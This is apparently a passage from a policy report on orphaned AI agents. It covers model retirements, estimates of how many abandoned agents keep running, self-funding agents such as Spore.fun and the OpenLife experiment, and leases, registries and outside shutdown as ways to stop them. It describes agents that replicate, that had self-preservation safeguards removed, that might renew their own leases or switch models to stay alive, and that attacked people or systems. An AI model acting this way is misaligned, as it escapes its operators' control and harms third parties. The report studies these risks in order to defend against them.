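| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | OpenAI | January 14, 2027 | 29 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | Snowflake, a data company | May 1, 2026 | 11 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | June 15, 2026 | 13 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 version | OpenAI | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
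| GPT-5.4 nano, March 2026 version | OpenAI | April 1, 2027 | 12 months |

Providers usually announce these dates by email. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces one such email, which lists a preview model for agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard among those shutting down on July 23, 2026. If nobody reads an orphaned agent's mail, the first sign is an error. For a dormant agent, that error may come months after the retirement date, when something next triggers the agent. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make warned customers of its automation platform that any workflow still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 after that date would fail when it ran.

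Model retirement can also force an operator to pay attention to an agent before abandoning it. The refund agent ran without its contractor for 18 months before the travel firm closed. If it had used a fixed model version with GPT-5's 16-month life, the provider would have retired that version during those 18 months, and the office manager would have had to find somebody to switch the agent to another model. The agent could have run until the firm closed without this work only if its model version was long-lived, like the GPT-4o version in the table, or if the provider upgraded the model automatically.

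An agent stops acting when its model is retired, but its server and keys stay in place. Attackers who break into an old Langflow server can copy the keys stored there whether or not the agent still works. This risk lasts until the host wipes the server or somebody cancels the keys.

### What keeps an agent running

Some services replace a retiring model automatically. *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a tracking page from Change Radar, reported that Microsoft would start upgrading standard GPT-4o deployments on March 9, 2026, three weeks before it retired them. An answer on Microsoft Learn, the company's help site, warned that deployments fixed to an old version would break on the retirement date. Whether an abandoned agent keeps running could therefore depend on one setting, possibly chosen years earlier.

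An agent can stop working even if it requests a model by its general name instead of a dated version. OpenAI is retiring the general name "gpt-5" on the same day as the dated version, so an agent that requests "gpt-5" will fail rather than move to GPT-6. Names that end in "latest" can also expire, as the one for the chat version of GPT-4o did in February 2026.

A developer can program an agent to try a second model when the first returns an error. OpenAI also lets programs look up a model's shutdown date, so an agent that can edit its own settings could in principle find a replacement and switch. The OpenClaw agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could rewrite their own instructions and run any command on their machines. Such an agent might keep running without help after its first model was shut down, as long as the new one could be billed to someone's account.

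Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, but only people who run those files themselves avoid depending on a provider. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* lists two of OpenAI's open-weight models among those the company was withdrawing from its service. Customers lost access to Snowflake's copies, but anyone with a copy on their own machine could keep using it.

An agent that runs on a local model is the closest match to an old router. Suppose a hobbyist's mail-sorting agent runs on a small computer that draws 50 watts on average. The computer uses about 440 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, which costs roughly €130 at €0.30 per kilowatt-hour, compared with about €26 for a 10-watt router. The owner is more likely to notice the higher cost, but many households would not trace it to one machine, and the agent would keep running until the hardware failed, the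 mail password changed or somebody unplugged the computer.

### How many orphaned agents would accumulate?

The number of orphaned agents depends on how many agents lose their operators each year and how long they keep running afterward. Suppose *R* agents are orphaned each year, and orphaned agents stop at a yearly rate *m*. A pool of *P* orphaned agents gains *R* and loses *mP* a year, so it stops growing when *P* = *R*/*m*.

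If half of any group of orphans stop within *h* years, then *m* = 0.693/*h*. With *R* = 100,000 and a median life of six months, *m* is about 1.39 and the pool settles at about 72,000 agents. With a median life of five years, *m* is about 0.139 and the pool settles at about 720,000. These inputs are assumptions, since nobody has measured *R* and neither median comes from data on real agents.

The retirement dates offer a rough check on the lower figure. Suppose every agent starts on a new model version that lasts 16 months, is never upgraded, and loses its operator at a random time during those 16 months. The average orphan would then have eight months left before its model is retired, so 100,000 new orphans a year would mean about 67,000 running at any given time.

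A small share of long-lived agents can greatly increase the number of abandoned agents still running. If 90% of newly abandoned agents have a median life of six months and 10% have one of five years, the number still running levels off at about 137,000, and slightly more than half of those are long-lived. The share of agents that run on local models or upgrade automatically may therefore matter more than how quickly a typical agent stops.

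A pool of abandoned agents that starts from zero reaches half its final size after one median life. In the five-year case, the pool would contain about 360,000 agents after five years. Companies have used language-model agents widely for less than five years, so if abandoned agents last for years, most of the accumulation is still to come. If *R* rises every year, as it probably will while companies keep adding agents, the pool will keep growing.

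### Agents that pay for themselves

A self-funding agent pays for its own computing from money it holds or earns, so it doesn't need an operator's payment card. It keeps its money in a cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone with the secret key can use without proving their identity to a bank. Some hosts and model services accept cryptocurrency. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that handle money, describes x402, which builds payment into ordinary web requests so that an agent can buy data or computing time without a person approving the purchase.

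Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition for such an agent to support itself. Over a day or a week, its expected income must at least equal the combined cost of model calls, other paid tools, its server, transaction fees and failed attempts. They describe four levels of independence:

1. A human sponsor pays for the agent, and cancelling its accounts ends it.
2. The agent covers its own costs but runs on one host, which can still shut it down.
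3. The agent copies itself to new hosts faster than people can remove the copies.
4. The agent also changes its methods when platforms block it or its income falls.

The closest to a working example is Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the team behind the computing network Phala launched in December 2024. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed its agents for about four months. Each agent issued a memecoin, a cryptocurrency bought mainly for speculation, and used the proceeds to pay Phala for computing. It ran in a sealed part of the processor that even the machine's owner could not inspect. When its coin reached a market value of $500,000, the agent created new agents with slightly altered settings. The rules required any agent whose coin did not reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, to destroy itself.

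The original agent had 13 descendants over the next four generations. By May 18, 2025, only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet. Some of the others may have stopped because of the self-destruction rule, not because they ran out of money.

The experiment showed that an agent can pay for its computing from its own wallet for months. But its income came from speculators during a boom, so it doesn't show that an agent can cover its costs by working. The developers also had to rescue the project by changing the launch procedure twice to stop automated traders from buying up new coins the instant they appeared. They had a switch that could end any agent, and X, the social network where the agents advertised their coins, could suspend the agents' accounts. Participants interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) made a similar point about blockchain agents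 in general, and one said that most collapse when somebody cuts off their data feeds or access to outside services.

Savings could keep an abandoned agent running longer than earnings could. At $15 a day, $114,072 would last almost 21 years if it kept its value, though the Spore.fun agent's actual costs may have been quite different. Someone who left $54,750 in a wallet could fund a $15-a-day agent for ten years even if it earned nothing. Hu and Fangting add that a blockchain agent that runs out of money only freezes, and anyone can revive it later by adding funds, so *m* overstates how many of these agents stop for good.

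### The experiment with six agents and $600

A story circulated in 2026 about an agent that seemed to pay for its own operation. According to Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, a Japanese team gave six agents $600 each and left them unattended. Five ran out of money, but the sixth, Sami, was still running five months later after seeking paid programming work and selling books. Enterprise DNA took the story from a thread on X and advised readers to treat the details carefully.

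*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), the paper by the researchers who ran the experiment, gives a different account. It reports that none of the six agents earned enough to keep going before the initial $600 ran out. From May 9, 2026, the team kept the agents running with an allowance of $15 a day, so Sami was not the only survivor. The researchers also created accounts for the agents, repaired failures, added tools and could stop any agent.

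Around day 79, Sami compiled 20 of its essays into a book, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5, enough to pay for eight hours at the allowance rate. Masumori and colleagues describe the sale as the first income an agent had earned outside tasks they assigned.

Sami's blog, samiopenlife, also reports a $50 payment for building a bot. If the payment was genuine, the bot may have been an assigned task. The blog is a poor source for Sami's costs because two of its posts calculate total spending by multiplying the number of days by different daily budgets. *What $15 a Day Buys You* reports $870 after 58 days, at $15 a day, while *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* uses $30 a day for the whole period. Together, the totals imply that Sami spent $71 a day in the three weeks between them.

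*The Agent in the Paper Is Not Me* (samiopenlife, 2026) shows that Sami was still publishing in August. But its reported income by mid-June was only $55, including the $50, which is less than four days' allowance.

The agents struggled partly because websites exclude automated users. Sign-up pages required phone numbers or used puzzles meant to keep programs out. According to its blog, one publishing site banned Sami, another suspended it, and a marketplace for agents rejected all its bids. Masumori and colleagues also found that a model competent at solving assigned problems is much weaker at finding problems whose solution would help it keep running.

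An idle agent still spends money each time it wakes. At first, the researchers' settings woke an agent every five minutes, and dozens of wake-ups a night used most of its daily budget. If each wake-up costs three cents, 288 a day cost $8.64, and $600 would last about ten weeks even if the agent did nothing else. An abandoned agent that checks its mail every five minutes would exhaust a prepaid balance much sooner than one that checks it once a day.

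The agents also differed from most abandoned agents because the researchers had designed them to stay in operation rather than to carry out an assigned task. OpenClaw, the software they ran on, normally includes an instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. The team removed that instruction and described the agents as artificial life. The agents' unprompted activity then rose steeply, although other changes may have contributed. A forgotten assistant with OpenClaw's standard instructions would have less reason to look for money when its account ran low.

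### Forecasts of agents that nobody can stop

*On the Loose*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that self-funding agents beyond anyone's control are inevitable. It says today's best models may already have the necessary abilities, and some people plan to release such agents deliberately. According to the essay, the only natural limit on their spread is the cost of computing. Competition would probably push the price of simple online work down to what an agent needs to keep running, so the essay predicts that many agents will turn to crime, which can pay better.

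Qu and colleagues call self-funding agents a near-term possibility, but acknowledge a gap in the evidence. In tests, agents can complete some paid tasks for less than the tasks are worth, but those tests mostly give an agent one isolated task at a time. An agent supporting itself would also have to find customers, pass identity checks and adapt when prices change. One of the paper's examples of real income is an agent that, according to a LinkedIn post, published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The post does not show whether the income continued.

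Falling prices could help such agents, but the gap between earnings and costs in the Japanese experiment was large. Sami reportedly earned $55 over 85 days, or about 65 cents a day, so its costs would have had to fall to about a twenty-third of the allowance for it to break even. Cheaper models would also bring in more competitors for the same work. But the experiment used models from the first half of 2026, and newer ones are better at long tasks, so a repeat might go differently.

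There appears to be no public evidence of an agent that lost its operator and then paid its own running costs through ordinary work for a year. Even the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had not escaped their operator's control. Hyperdimensional points out that their models were still running on OpenAI's own computers, where staff could have cut the power. A convincing test of the forecast would be to give agents running on current models a fixed sum, with no further funding or human repairs, and publish their wallet records for a year.

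### Robots and other long-lived machines

Robots could stay in use for as long as routers do. Morabito and Tatipamula (2026) point out in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* that models and their software tools change within days or weeks, while robots, medical devices and vehicles may stay in service for years or decades. If a robot works for ten years and each model version lasts 16 months, its maker has to replace the model seven times. Each replacement may require new tests, and a regulator may have to approve a medical device again.

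A robot that relies on a model hosted by a provider can no longer plan if the provider withdraws it, though its motors and simpler controls may still work. A robot with the model on board can keep using the old version. Morabito and Tatipamula expect problems like those of earlier connected devices, which had failed updates, expired security certificates and makers that abandoned them while people were still using them.

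Robots will probably lose their maintainers more often than their owners. If the maker of a hospital's delivery robot closes, staff will still see the robot in the corridor and can switch it off. But the hospital has a reason to keep using it, because a replacement is expensive and the old one still works. Households keep old routers for the same reason.

### How far the comparison with routers holds

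The comparison with routers works best for agents that run a local model and need no paid service. Agents that rent a model from a provider are likely to stop sooner, and the provider can cut off their access remotely.

Agents also differ from one another more than routers do. The AryStinger attackers could reuse the same script on thousands of D-Link routers. Two companies' refund agents may have different instructions, tools and keys, so a planted message that works on one may fail on the other. But agents do share software, so a single flaw in Langflow can expose every copy of the affected version.

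| | Unsupported router | Agent with a rented model | Agent with a local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime without an owner | Often years; ends when the hardware fails or the connection closes | Probably months to about two years; longer with automatic payments and upgrades | Possibly years; ends when the hardware or an essential credential fails |
| Reach | The household's traffic, and attacks on others through its internet address | Every system its credentials open | The same, plus files and devices on the local network |
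| Remote shutdown | Hard; the internet provider can disconnect the household | Possible for the model provider or host, if they can identify the agent | Hard; others can cancel its credentials but not stop the program |
| Ease of repair | Usually impossible without the maker, so the owner has to replace it | Often easy for someone with access, who can install a patch or change the model | Similar, but someone may need to reach the machine itself |
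| Sameness across copies | High within a model | Low for instructions and credentials, high for shared software and models | Low for instructions and settings, high for shared software and downloaded models |

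## Can agents be built to expire?

Most agents today keep running when people do nothing. Many abandoned ones eventually stop because a payment card is cancelled or a model is retired, but nobody chose those dates with safety in mind. A developer can instead give an agent a lease, which is permission that ends at a set time unless somebody renews it. A lease protects well against neglect if renewal requires a person and the agent does not control the deadline, but it does little against an operator who wants the agent to run forever.

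### The stages of a lease

Suppose the payment company gives the travel firm's refund agent a key that lasts 90 days. The payment company keeps the expiry date on its own computers, so the agent can't change it. Two weeks before the key expires, the payment company writes to the office manager, who logs in, reviews recent refunds and renews the key for another 90 days. If the manager does nothing, the key expires and the payment company refuses any payment request made with it.

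A well-designed lease also includes a safe stop. Shortly before the key expires, the agent stops accepting new claims, finishes those it has begun, and tells other customers to contact the firm or their bank.

With this lease, the payment key would have stopped working within 90 days of the manager's last renewal. If the firm closed at a random point in the lease, the key would keep working for an average of 45 days after the closure. The lease would have shortened the stranger's attack in the earlier example but probably not prevented it, since the first false claim succeeded within about three weeks.

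Some agents hand tasks to other agents, and a lease has to cover those agents too. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose that any permission an agent passes on should have a limited scope, an expiry date and a way to revoke it, and should never exceed the agent's own permission. A helper's permission should therefore end no later than that of the agent it works for. The proposal is a design without test results.

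### Where to put the timer

A timer can sit in several places, and an attacker who has broken into the agent's server can defeat some of them.

| Place | Who enforces the deadline | What remains after the deadline | Does it hold if an attacker controls the server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | The system that issued the key | The agent's other keys | Yes, if the attacker cannot renew it |
| Host | The company that rents out the server | Any keys the attacker has copied | Yes for that server, but the attacker can use copied keys elsewhere |
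| Model access | The model provider | The server and its stored keys | Partly, because the attacker can connect another model |
| Spending limit | The payment company or model provider | Anything that costs nothing | Yes, but the attacker can spend what is left |
| The agent's own program | The program itself | Every key | No, because the attacker can delete the timer |

A spending limit works as a lease only if a person has to top up the budget. A monthly allowance that resets automatically limits the damage an agent can do each month but lets it keep running indefinitely.

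An attacker who can only plant text in an email has less power than one who controls the server. The text can change what the model decides, but it cannot alter a timer in the surrounding program unless the agent can edit that program, as the OpenClaw agents in *Agents of Chaos* could.

When a key expires, every copy of it also stops working, including any the contractor kept. Short-lived agents are common, but NIST, the American standards agency, warns that some people who deploy them don't realise the agents' credentials should be short-lived too.

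These deadlines do little if the agent can renew its own lease. Renewal should require something the agent lacks, such as a code sent to the office manager's phone. A renewal link sent by email is much weaker if the agent reads the mailbox, because an agent instructed to deal with incoming messages might open the link and extend its own lease.

### End dates, inactivity and human confirmation

A fixed end date suits an agent built for a project that has one, because nobody needs to remember to shut the agent down when the project finishes. But people who don't know when a task should stop may choose a distant date to be safe, and an access key that lasts ten years offers little protection.

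A rule that stops inactive agents requires less of people. *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs* (Bradley, 2026) describes one that Microsoft offers for agents registered in Entra, its account system. Microsoft notifies an agent's owners and sponsors after 60 days without activity, disables the agent's identity after 90 days and deletes the identity after 455.

Based on the Arrakis figures for 60 and 180 days, a 90-day rule would have disabled between 44% and 76% of enabled agents, possibly including useful ones that run once a year. It would have missed every orphaned agent that runs daily. If the system counts any run as activity, a stranger can keep a forgotten agent from expiring by repeatedly triggering it.

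Periodic confirmation comes closest to testing whether an agent has an operator. When the office manager renews the lease, the payment company learns that somebody knows about the agent and can still get into the account, but not whether the manager reads the log. Confirmation also takes time, so it makes most sense for agents that can pay people, write to outsiders or read customer records. An inactivity rule and a distant end date would probably be enough for a harmless agent that sorts one person's mail.

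### What web certificates show

Web certificates are the best precedent for leases. A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real website of a bank, for example. A certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain name. Browsers warn users when a certificate has expired.

The industry's first common rules allowed certificates to last 60 months. By 2020 the limit was 398 days, and in April 2025 the industry agreed to reduce it in three steps. DigiCert, a certificate authority, lists these as 200 days from March 15, 2026, 100 days from March 15, 2027 and 47 days from March 15, 2029.

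Certificate issuers approved the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) by 25 votes to none, with five abstentions, and all four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) supported it. Ristić recalls in *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days* that when issuers refused an earlier reduction in 2020, Apple imposed the 398-day limit by itself, and issuers had to comply because so many people use Apple's products. No company has comparable power over all AI agents, although a large model provider could impose leases on the agents that call its models.

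The forum's reasons for shorter lifetimes also apply to agents. A certificate records facts that were true on the day of issue, and the longer it lasts, the more likely they are to have changed. An issuer can revoke a bad certificate early, but somebody first has to notice the problem, and browsers then have to check for the revocation. Issuers also sometimes miss revocation deadlines. An expiry date needs no further action from the issuer or the website. This matters even more for an orphaned agent, because its operator is no longer there to request revocation.

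Shorter certificate lifetimes mean more renewals. Akamai, an internet services company, estimates that moving from yearly to 47-day certificates multiplies the work by nine, and warns that tracking renewals in a spreadsheet will lead to outages. Many websites therefore use a program that proves control of the domain, for example by placing a file on the site, and installs the new certificate without human help.

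Such a program would have kept renewing the certificate for the travel firm's website after the firm closed, until the domain or the server lapsed. Automatic renewal proves that a machine is running and still controls the domain name, but not that anybody is responsible for the machine. The domain checks do catch a change of ownership. From 2029, an issuer can reuse a check for only 10 days, compared with 398 under the old rules, so a former owner will lose the ability to get new certificates soon after the domain changes hands.

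South describes a similar arrangement for agents, in which a company's systems give each agent a short-lived identity and replace it automatically, so the agent needs no permanent keys. A thief could then use a copied credential for perhaps an hour instead of years. But an orphaned agent would go on receiving replacements. To prevent that, a company could let its systems replace the agent's credentials every hour, but end their permission to do so after 90 days unless a person renewed it.

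### How long should a lease last?

A shorter lease gives an orphaned agent less time to do harm but requires more renewals. Let *L* be the lease length in years, *a* the yearly rate at which agents lose their operators, *h* the harm an orphaned agent does per year, and *c* the cost of one renewal.

If operators disappear at random times, an orphan has half a lease left on average, or *L*/2 years. The expected harm is therefore *ahL*/2 a year. The operator renews the lease 1/*L* times a year, which costs *c*/*L*. The total is:

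Yearly cost = *ahL*/2 + *c*/*L*

This cost is lowest where its slope, *ah*/2 − *c*/*L*², is zero. Solving for *L* gives:

*L* = √(2*c*/(*ah*))

If one agent in five loses its operator each year, an orphaned agent does $5,000 of harm a year, and each renewal costs $20 of a manager's time, then *L* is √(40/1,000) = 0.2 years, or 73 days.

| Lease | Expected harm per year | Renewal cost per year | Total |
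|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $41 | $243 | $284 |
| 73 days | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| 90 days | $123 | $81 | $204 |
| Half a year | $250 | $40 | $290 |
| One year | $500 | $20 | $520 |

An operator doesn't need to get the lease length exactly right. A 90-day lease costs only 2% more than the best one, and a lease of twice or half the best length costs 25% more. But the best length depends heavily on how much harm an orphaned agent would do, so a company should not use the same lease for every agent. The best lease is 23 days for an agent that would do $50,000 of harm a year, and about two years for one that would do $50.

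The values of *a*, *h* and *c* are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for real agents. The formula also assumes that few agents lose their operators within a single lease, so the two-year result is approximate.

The formula also assumes that harm builds up evenly. A thief can empty an account in minutes, and no practical lease is short enough to prevent that. If the rate of harm instead starts at zero and grows steadily as the software ages, the first weeks matter less and the best lease is longer, about 113 days for the same $5,000 of harm in the first year. Some orphans also stop early because a bill goes unpaid, so the formula overstates the harm from long leases.

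The operator may also choose a lease length other than the one that is best for everyone, because the operator pays for every renewal while much of the harm may fall on strangers. An operator who counted only a tenth of the harm would prefer a lease of 231 days.

### Ending access and removing the identity

When a key expires, the agent loses access to one system, but its identity (its entry in a company's list of accounts) may remain. Someone who controls that identity may be able to obtain a new key. The off-boarding process South proposes therefore deletes the identity too.

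South suggests using SCIM, a standard that companies already use to open and close staff accounts across many applications. An experimental extension would list agents in the same system as people and let one delete command remove an agent from every connected application, provided each application supported the extension. The travel firm's booking system and payment company had only issued keys, so neither could have identified which agent to delete.

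An agent can also have more than one entry to remove. In Entra, it can have both an agent identity and a user account, and the two can have different access rights. An administrator who closes one therefore needs to check the other. Identities come from a shared template called a blueprint. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that an administrator can disable either an individual identity or a blueprint. Disabling a blueprint everywhere can break related agents in other organisations, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation.

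Deleting an agent's identity is riskier than disabling it, because the operator may later discover that the agent was useful. The free Entra policy allows a year between disabling an identity and deleting it, which is long enough for someone to notice the absence of even an agent that runs once a year.

### What agent platforms offered in 2026

Access packages in Microsoft Entra have most of the features of a lease. An administrator can give an agent access to particular resources until a set date. As the date approaches, Entra warns the agent's sponsor, who can request an extension if the organisation's policy permits it, though the extension may need new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, Entra ends the access on that date.

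Regular checks on the agents themselves came more slowly. In March, Microsoft (2026) told customers that administrators could write rules to detect unused or ownerless agents and alert the owner or disable the agent. In May, a customer asked whether Microsoft had an expiry policy or a way to make people confirm that they still used an agent. Microsoft replied that organisations could require such reviews but had to handle them manually for the time being. Later in the year, it previewed policies with periodic reconfirmation, a minimum number of sponsors and grace periods.

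The inactivity policy needs no premium licence, but an administrator has to switch it on. Administrators can exempt seasonal agents but cannot change the 60-, 90- and 455-day periods. As of late October, the policy was still a preview, which Microsoft does not recommend for production systems. Bradley, a technical architect who specialises in Entra, recommends turning it on anyway, after checking for seasonal agents and missing owners.

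Microsoft lets a sponsor disable an agent, but only an owner or administrator can re-enable it. This seems sensible, because stopping an agent that somebody needs is usually easier to fix than leaving a dangerous one running.

When a sponsor leaves, Entra transfers the role to the sponsor's manager so that a person is always accountable for the agent. The agent could still be an orphan by this report's definition, because the manager may never have heard of it. A lease makes the transfer more useful because the manager will eventually receive a renewal request, and the agent will lose its access if the manager ignores the request.

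These tools cover agents that an organisation has registered in Entra, so they would not have covered the refund agent, whose keys came from four separate companies. Common standards were also at an early stage. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026) asked companies what information an agent's identity should contain, and whether that information should be fixed or change with each task.

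### Missed renewals

A busy manager may miss a renewal and stop an agent that customers depend on. Adding the expected cost of an outage to *c*, the cost of each renewal, accounts for this risk. If the manager misses 2% of renewals and each miss costs $1,000, *c* rises by $20 and the best lease rises from 73 days to 103.

Repeated warnings to more than one person would be missed less often. The payment company could also limit the damage by letting the key expire in stages. For the first week, it might let the agent look up old payments but not make new ones, so the agent could still answer questions. If a month passes and nobody complains that the agent has stopped, the firm probably did not need it.

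### Stopping in the middle of a task

A lease can also expire partway through a task. South warns that a long task may outlast the access token it started with. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer and then loses access before it can record the payment. When somebody renews the lease, the agent finds the claim still open and may pay it again.

Two deadlines would largely prevent this. After the first, the agent takes no new claims but finishes the ones it has started. After the second, the payment company refuses the agent's key. If a claim never takes more than an hour, a one-day gap is plenty. An attacker who controls the agent can ignore the first deadline but not the second. The developer should also give each payment a unique number so that the payment company can reject duplicates.

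The order in which credentials lapse also matters. If the leases have unrelated end dates, the agent could lose access to the booking system but keep the payment key, as it did when the firm closed. The payment key should lapse first, or all the keys should lapse together. The loop should then shut down, because a model that can no longer pay might otherwise keep sending customers messages that their money is on its way.

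Stopping an agent safely is harder when it controls equipment. If an agent sets the temperature in a greenhouse, switching off the heating when its lease lapses could kill the plants. It would be safer to end the agent's right to change the settings and let an ordinary thermostat hold the last approved temperature. Similarly, a hospital delivery robot should return to its dock rather than halt in front of a fire door.

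Some equipment has no setting that is safe without supervision. The agent's lease should then end with an alarm, and the agent should keep control until a person agrees to take over. This gives up much of the lease's protection, because an orphaned agent would keep running if nobody answered the alarm. The owner of such equipment probably needs staff on call whether or not the agent has a lease. There appears to be no published test of how language-model agents behave when their permissions lapse during a task.

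### Confirmation by habit

A manager who receives many renewal requests may approve them all without reading them. South expects people to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents multiply, and warns that they may approve them reflexively.

Suppose there is a probability *r* that somebody renews an orphaned agent's lease without checking it each time it comes up for renewal. If the lease length is *L*, the agent runs for an average of *L*/2 + *Lr*/(1 − *r*) after losing its operator. That is about 37 days with a 73-day lease and careful checks (*r* = 0), but 60 days with a 30-day lease and careless approval 60% of the time (*r* = 0.6). A shorter lease can therefore leave orphaned agents running for longer if more frequent requests make people careless.

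A renewal request that shows what the agent has done would be harder to approve by habit. The office manager might see that refunds had doubled since the last renewal and have to give a reason before renewing the agent. A company could estimate *r* by occasionally adding a fictional agent to managers' lists and counting how often they renew it.

### Operators who remove the timer

An operator who runs free software on their own server can delete its timer or write a script that renews the lease. A timer at the payment company or model provider is harder to avoid, but a determined operator can use a local model and pay in cryptocurrency. Leases would therefore do little to stop the agent in Zittrain's example, which someone sets up to harass an enemy for years.

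Leases are better suited to agents that people forget. Free agent software could give every new agent a 90-day lease by default. Some users would turn it off on the first day, but a hobbyist who loses interest in an agent is unlikely to come back to turn off its lease.

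## Who can find and switch off an agent whose owner is gone?

An orphaned agent without a lease runs until a bill goes unpaid, its provider retires the model, or an outsider stops it. Several companies could stop the travel firm's refund agent within minutes, but they would first have to learn that it exists, that it is doing harm, and that nobody at the firm still needs it.

### What an outsider can see

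A customer who receives a strange reply from the refund agent sees only the text of the reply and the firm's email address. The operator of a website that the agent visits sees an internet address belonging to the host, and perhaps an account name. Scott Shambaugh knew the agent that attacked him only by its accounts, its blog and the name MJ Rathbun.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that evidence linking an agent to its operator usually exists, but different parties hold different parts of it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the traffic that OpenAI was responsible. The link emerged only when two separate investigations came together. A customer of a travel firm that has closed would have no investigators to make such a link.

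The paper proposes a protocol that would let a victim send a record of an interaction with an agent to the company responsible for the agent's service. The company would match the record to a session and an account, and could then warn the operator, restrict or end the agent's access, and preserve evidence. Agents would not have to reveal their operators all the time. If the agent is orphaned, nobody would receive the warning, but the company could still cut off the agent's access. The protocol would help much less with an agent that runs a local model on its owner's computer.

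### Identifiers and registries

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has developed the idea of agent identifiers with several groups of co-authors. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes an identifier as a label on some of an agent's outputs that tells certain recipients an agent is involved. A unique identifier could also link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes a separate identifier for each running copy of a system, much as each Boeing 747 has its own. Investigators can use an aircraft's number to find others of the same type, and an agent's identifier could similarly help them find other agents built on the same faulty version of Langflow.

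An identifier can link an agent to its operator without making the operator's name public. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares identifiers to licence plates, which can be traced to a driver through a registry, and suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the operator's name and release it only to authorised parties.

An orphaned agent's identifier would still lead to an operator who is gone, so the operator's name is probably the least useful part of the record. The names of the host and the model provider would be more useful, because those companies are likely to still exist. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" checks for firms that deal with agents, which include asking who can pause an agent or revoke its authority when something goes wrong.

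*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national registry of "A-corps", legal entities through which agents would do business. Strangers could look up each entity's owners and its public keys, which are codes for checking digital signatures. An agent would sign its requests, and the other party could check the signature against the registry in milliseconds. But a valid signature proves only that the agent holds the right key, and it may still hold that key after its owners are gone. To address this, the registry could require a person to submit a yearly filing for each entity and suspend entities that miss it.

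The European Union already has a register, but only for AI systems that its AI Act lists as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The register records that a system exists and who provides it, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. It would not include the refund agent or most agents that sort mail or update records.

Voluntary registration would also miss many of the agents that people later forget. The finance analyst who built a workflow without telling the security team probably wouldn't have registered it. Hosts and model providers could require an identifier before providing service, but they would need to agree on what it contains. NIST was still asking companies about that in February 2026.

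### Who can stop the refund agent?

The hosting company knows who rents the server, whether the bill is paid and how much data goes in and out, but it normally doesn't look at customers' files. It can switch the server off, which stops the agent and everything else on the machine, possibly including the firm's website. A less drastic step is to block the server's network connection and keep the disk, so that the firm or a liquidator can restart the server. Neither step disables keys that an attacker has already copied.

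The model provider can see more of what the agent is doing than anyone else, because the customer's email, the firm's instructions and the proposed action all pass through its computers. Privacy agreements may prevent it from keeping or reading them. The provider can disable the agent's model key. The refund agent would then stop acting, unless it had a second provider. Any other agent for which the firm uses the same key would also stop.

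Whoever issued a credential can usually block an agent's access most precisely. The company that runs the booking system can see which records the agent's key opens and when, but not why. It can revoke that key and every copy of it. But revoking only the booking key would recreate the situation the stranger exploited in the earlier example.

The payment company should therefore act first. It can see the amounts and the recipients, and might notice a run of €480 refunds to people who had never paid the firm. Blocking payments ends the most expensive harm at once, but it also stops refunds to honest customers. The model provider or the host should stop the agent itself soon afterwards.

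The registrar, the company that registered the firm's domain name, knows the least about the agent. It has the domain owner's contact and billing details, but it doesn't see the mail or web traffic. Suspending the domain would stop new emails and cancellation forms from reaching the agent. It would also take down the website and every other mailbox at that domain, but the agent's scheduled tasks would keep running. The registrar should suspend the domain rather than release it for a stranger to register.

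Being able to stop an orphaned agent does not by itself oblige any of these companies to look for one. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) found that controls move further out of the deploying organisation's reach as agents interact across organisations and on the open internet. For each risk, they identify who is in a position to act and describe the gap where no existing body is. When an agent has lost its operator, even simple problems have to be handled through those outside controls.

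In the United States, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the resulting report, lists the work still to be done. This includes clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users, but the list does not mention hosts, payment companies or registrars.

### How the FBI deleted PlugX

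Governments have removed harmful software from people's computers without asking the owners first. One example is PlugX, a program that hackers working for the Chinese state used to control other people's computers and steal files. On January 14, 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted it from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States.

This version of PlugX spread through USB drives and received commands from a server at one fixed internet address. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia gained control of that address for $7, and infected machines around the world began contacting Sekoia instead of the hackers. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. Sekoia and the French authorities worked out how to send it and shared the method with the FBI.

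The command made PlugX delete its files and the settings that started it with the computer. It then stopped the program and removed what was left, including the temporary script used for the removal. The owners did not have to do anything, and most of them probably never knew their machines were infected.

The FBI acted under nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania, the first obtained in August 2024 and the last expiring on January 3, 2025. Since 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge authorise investigators to remotely access hacked computers in many districts when investigating damage from the hacking.

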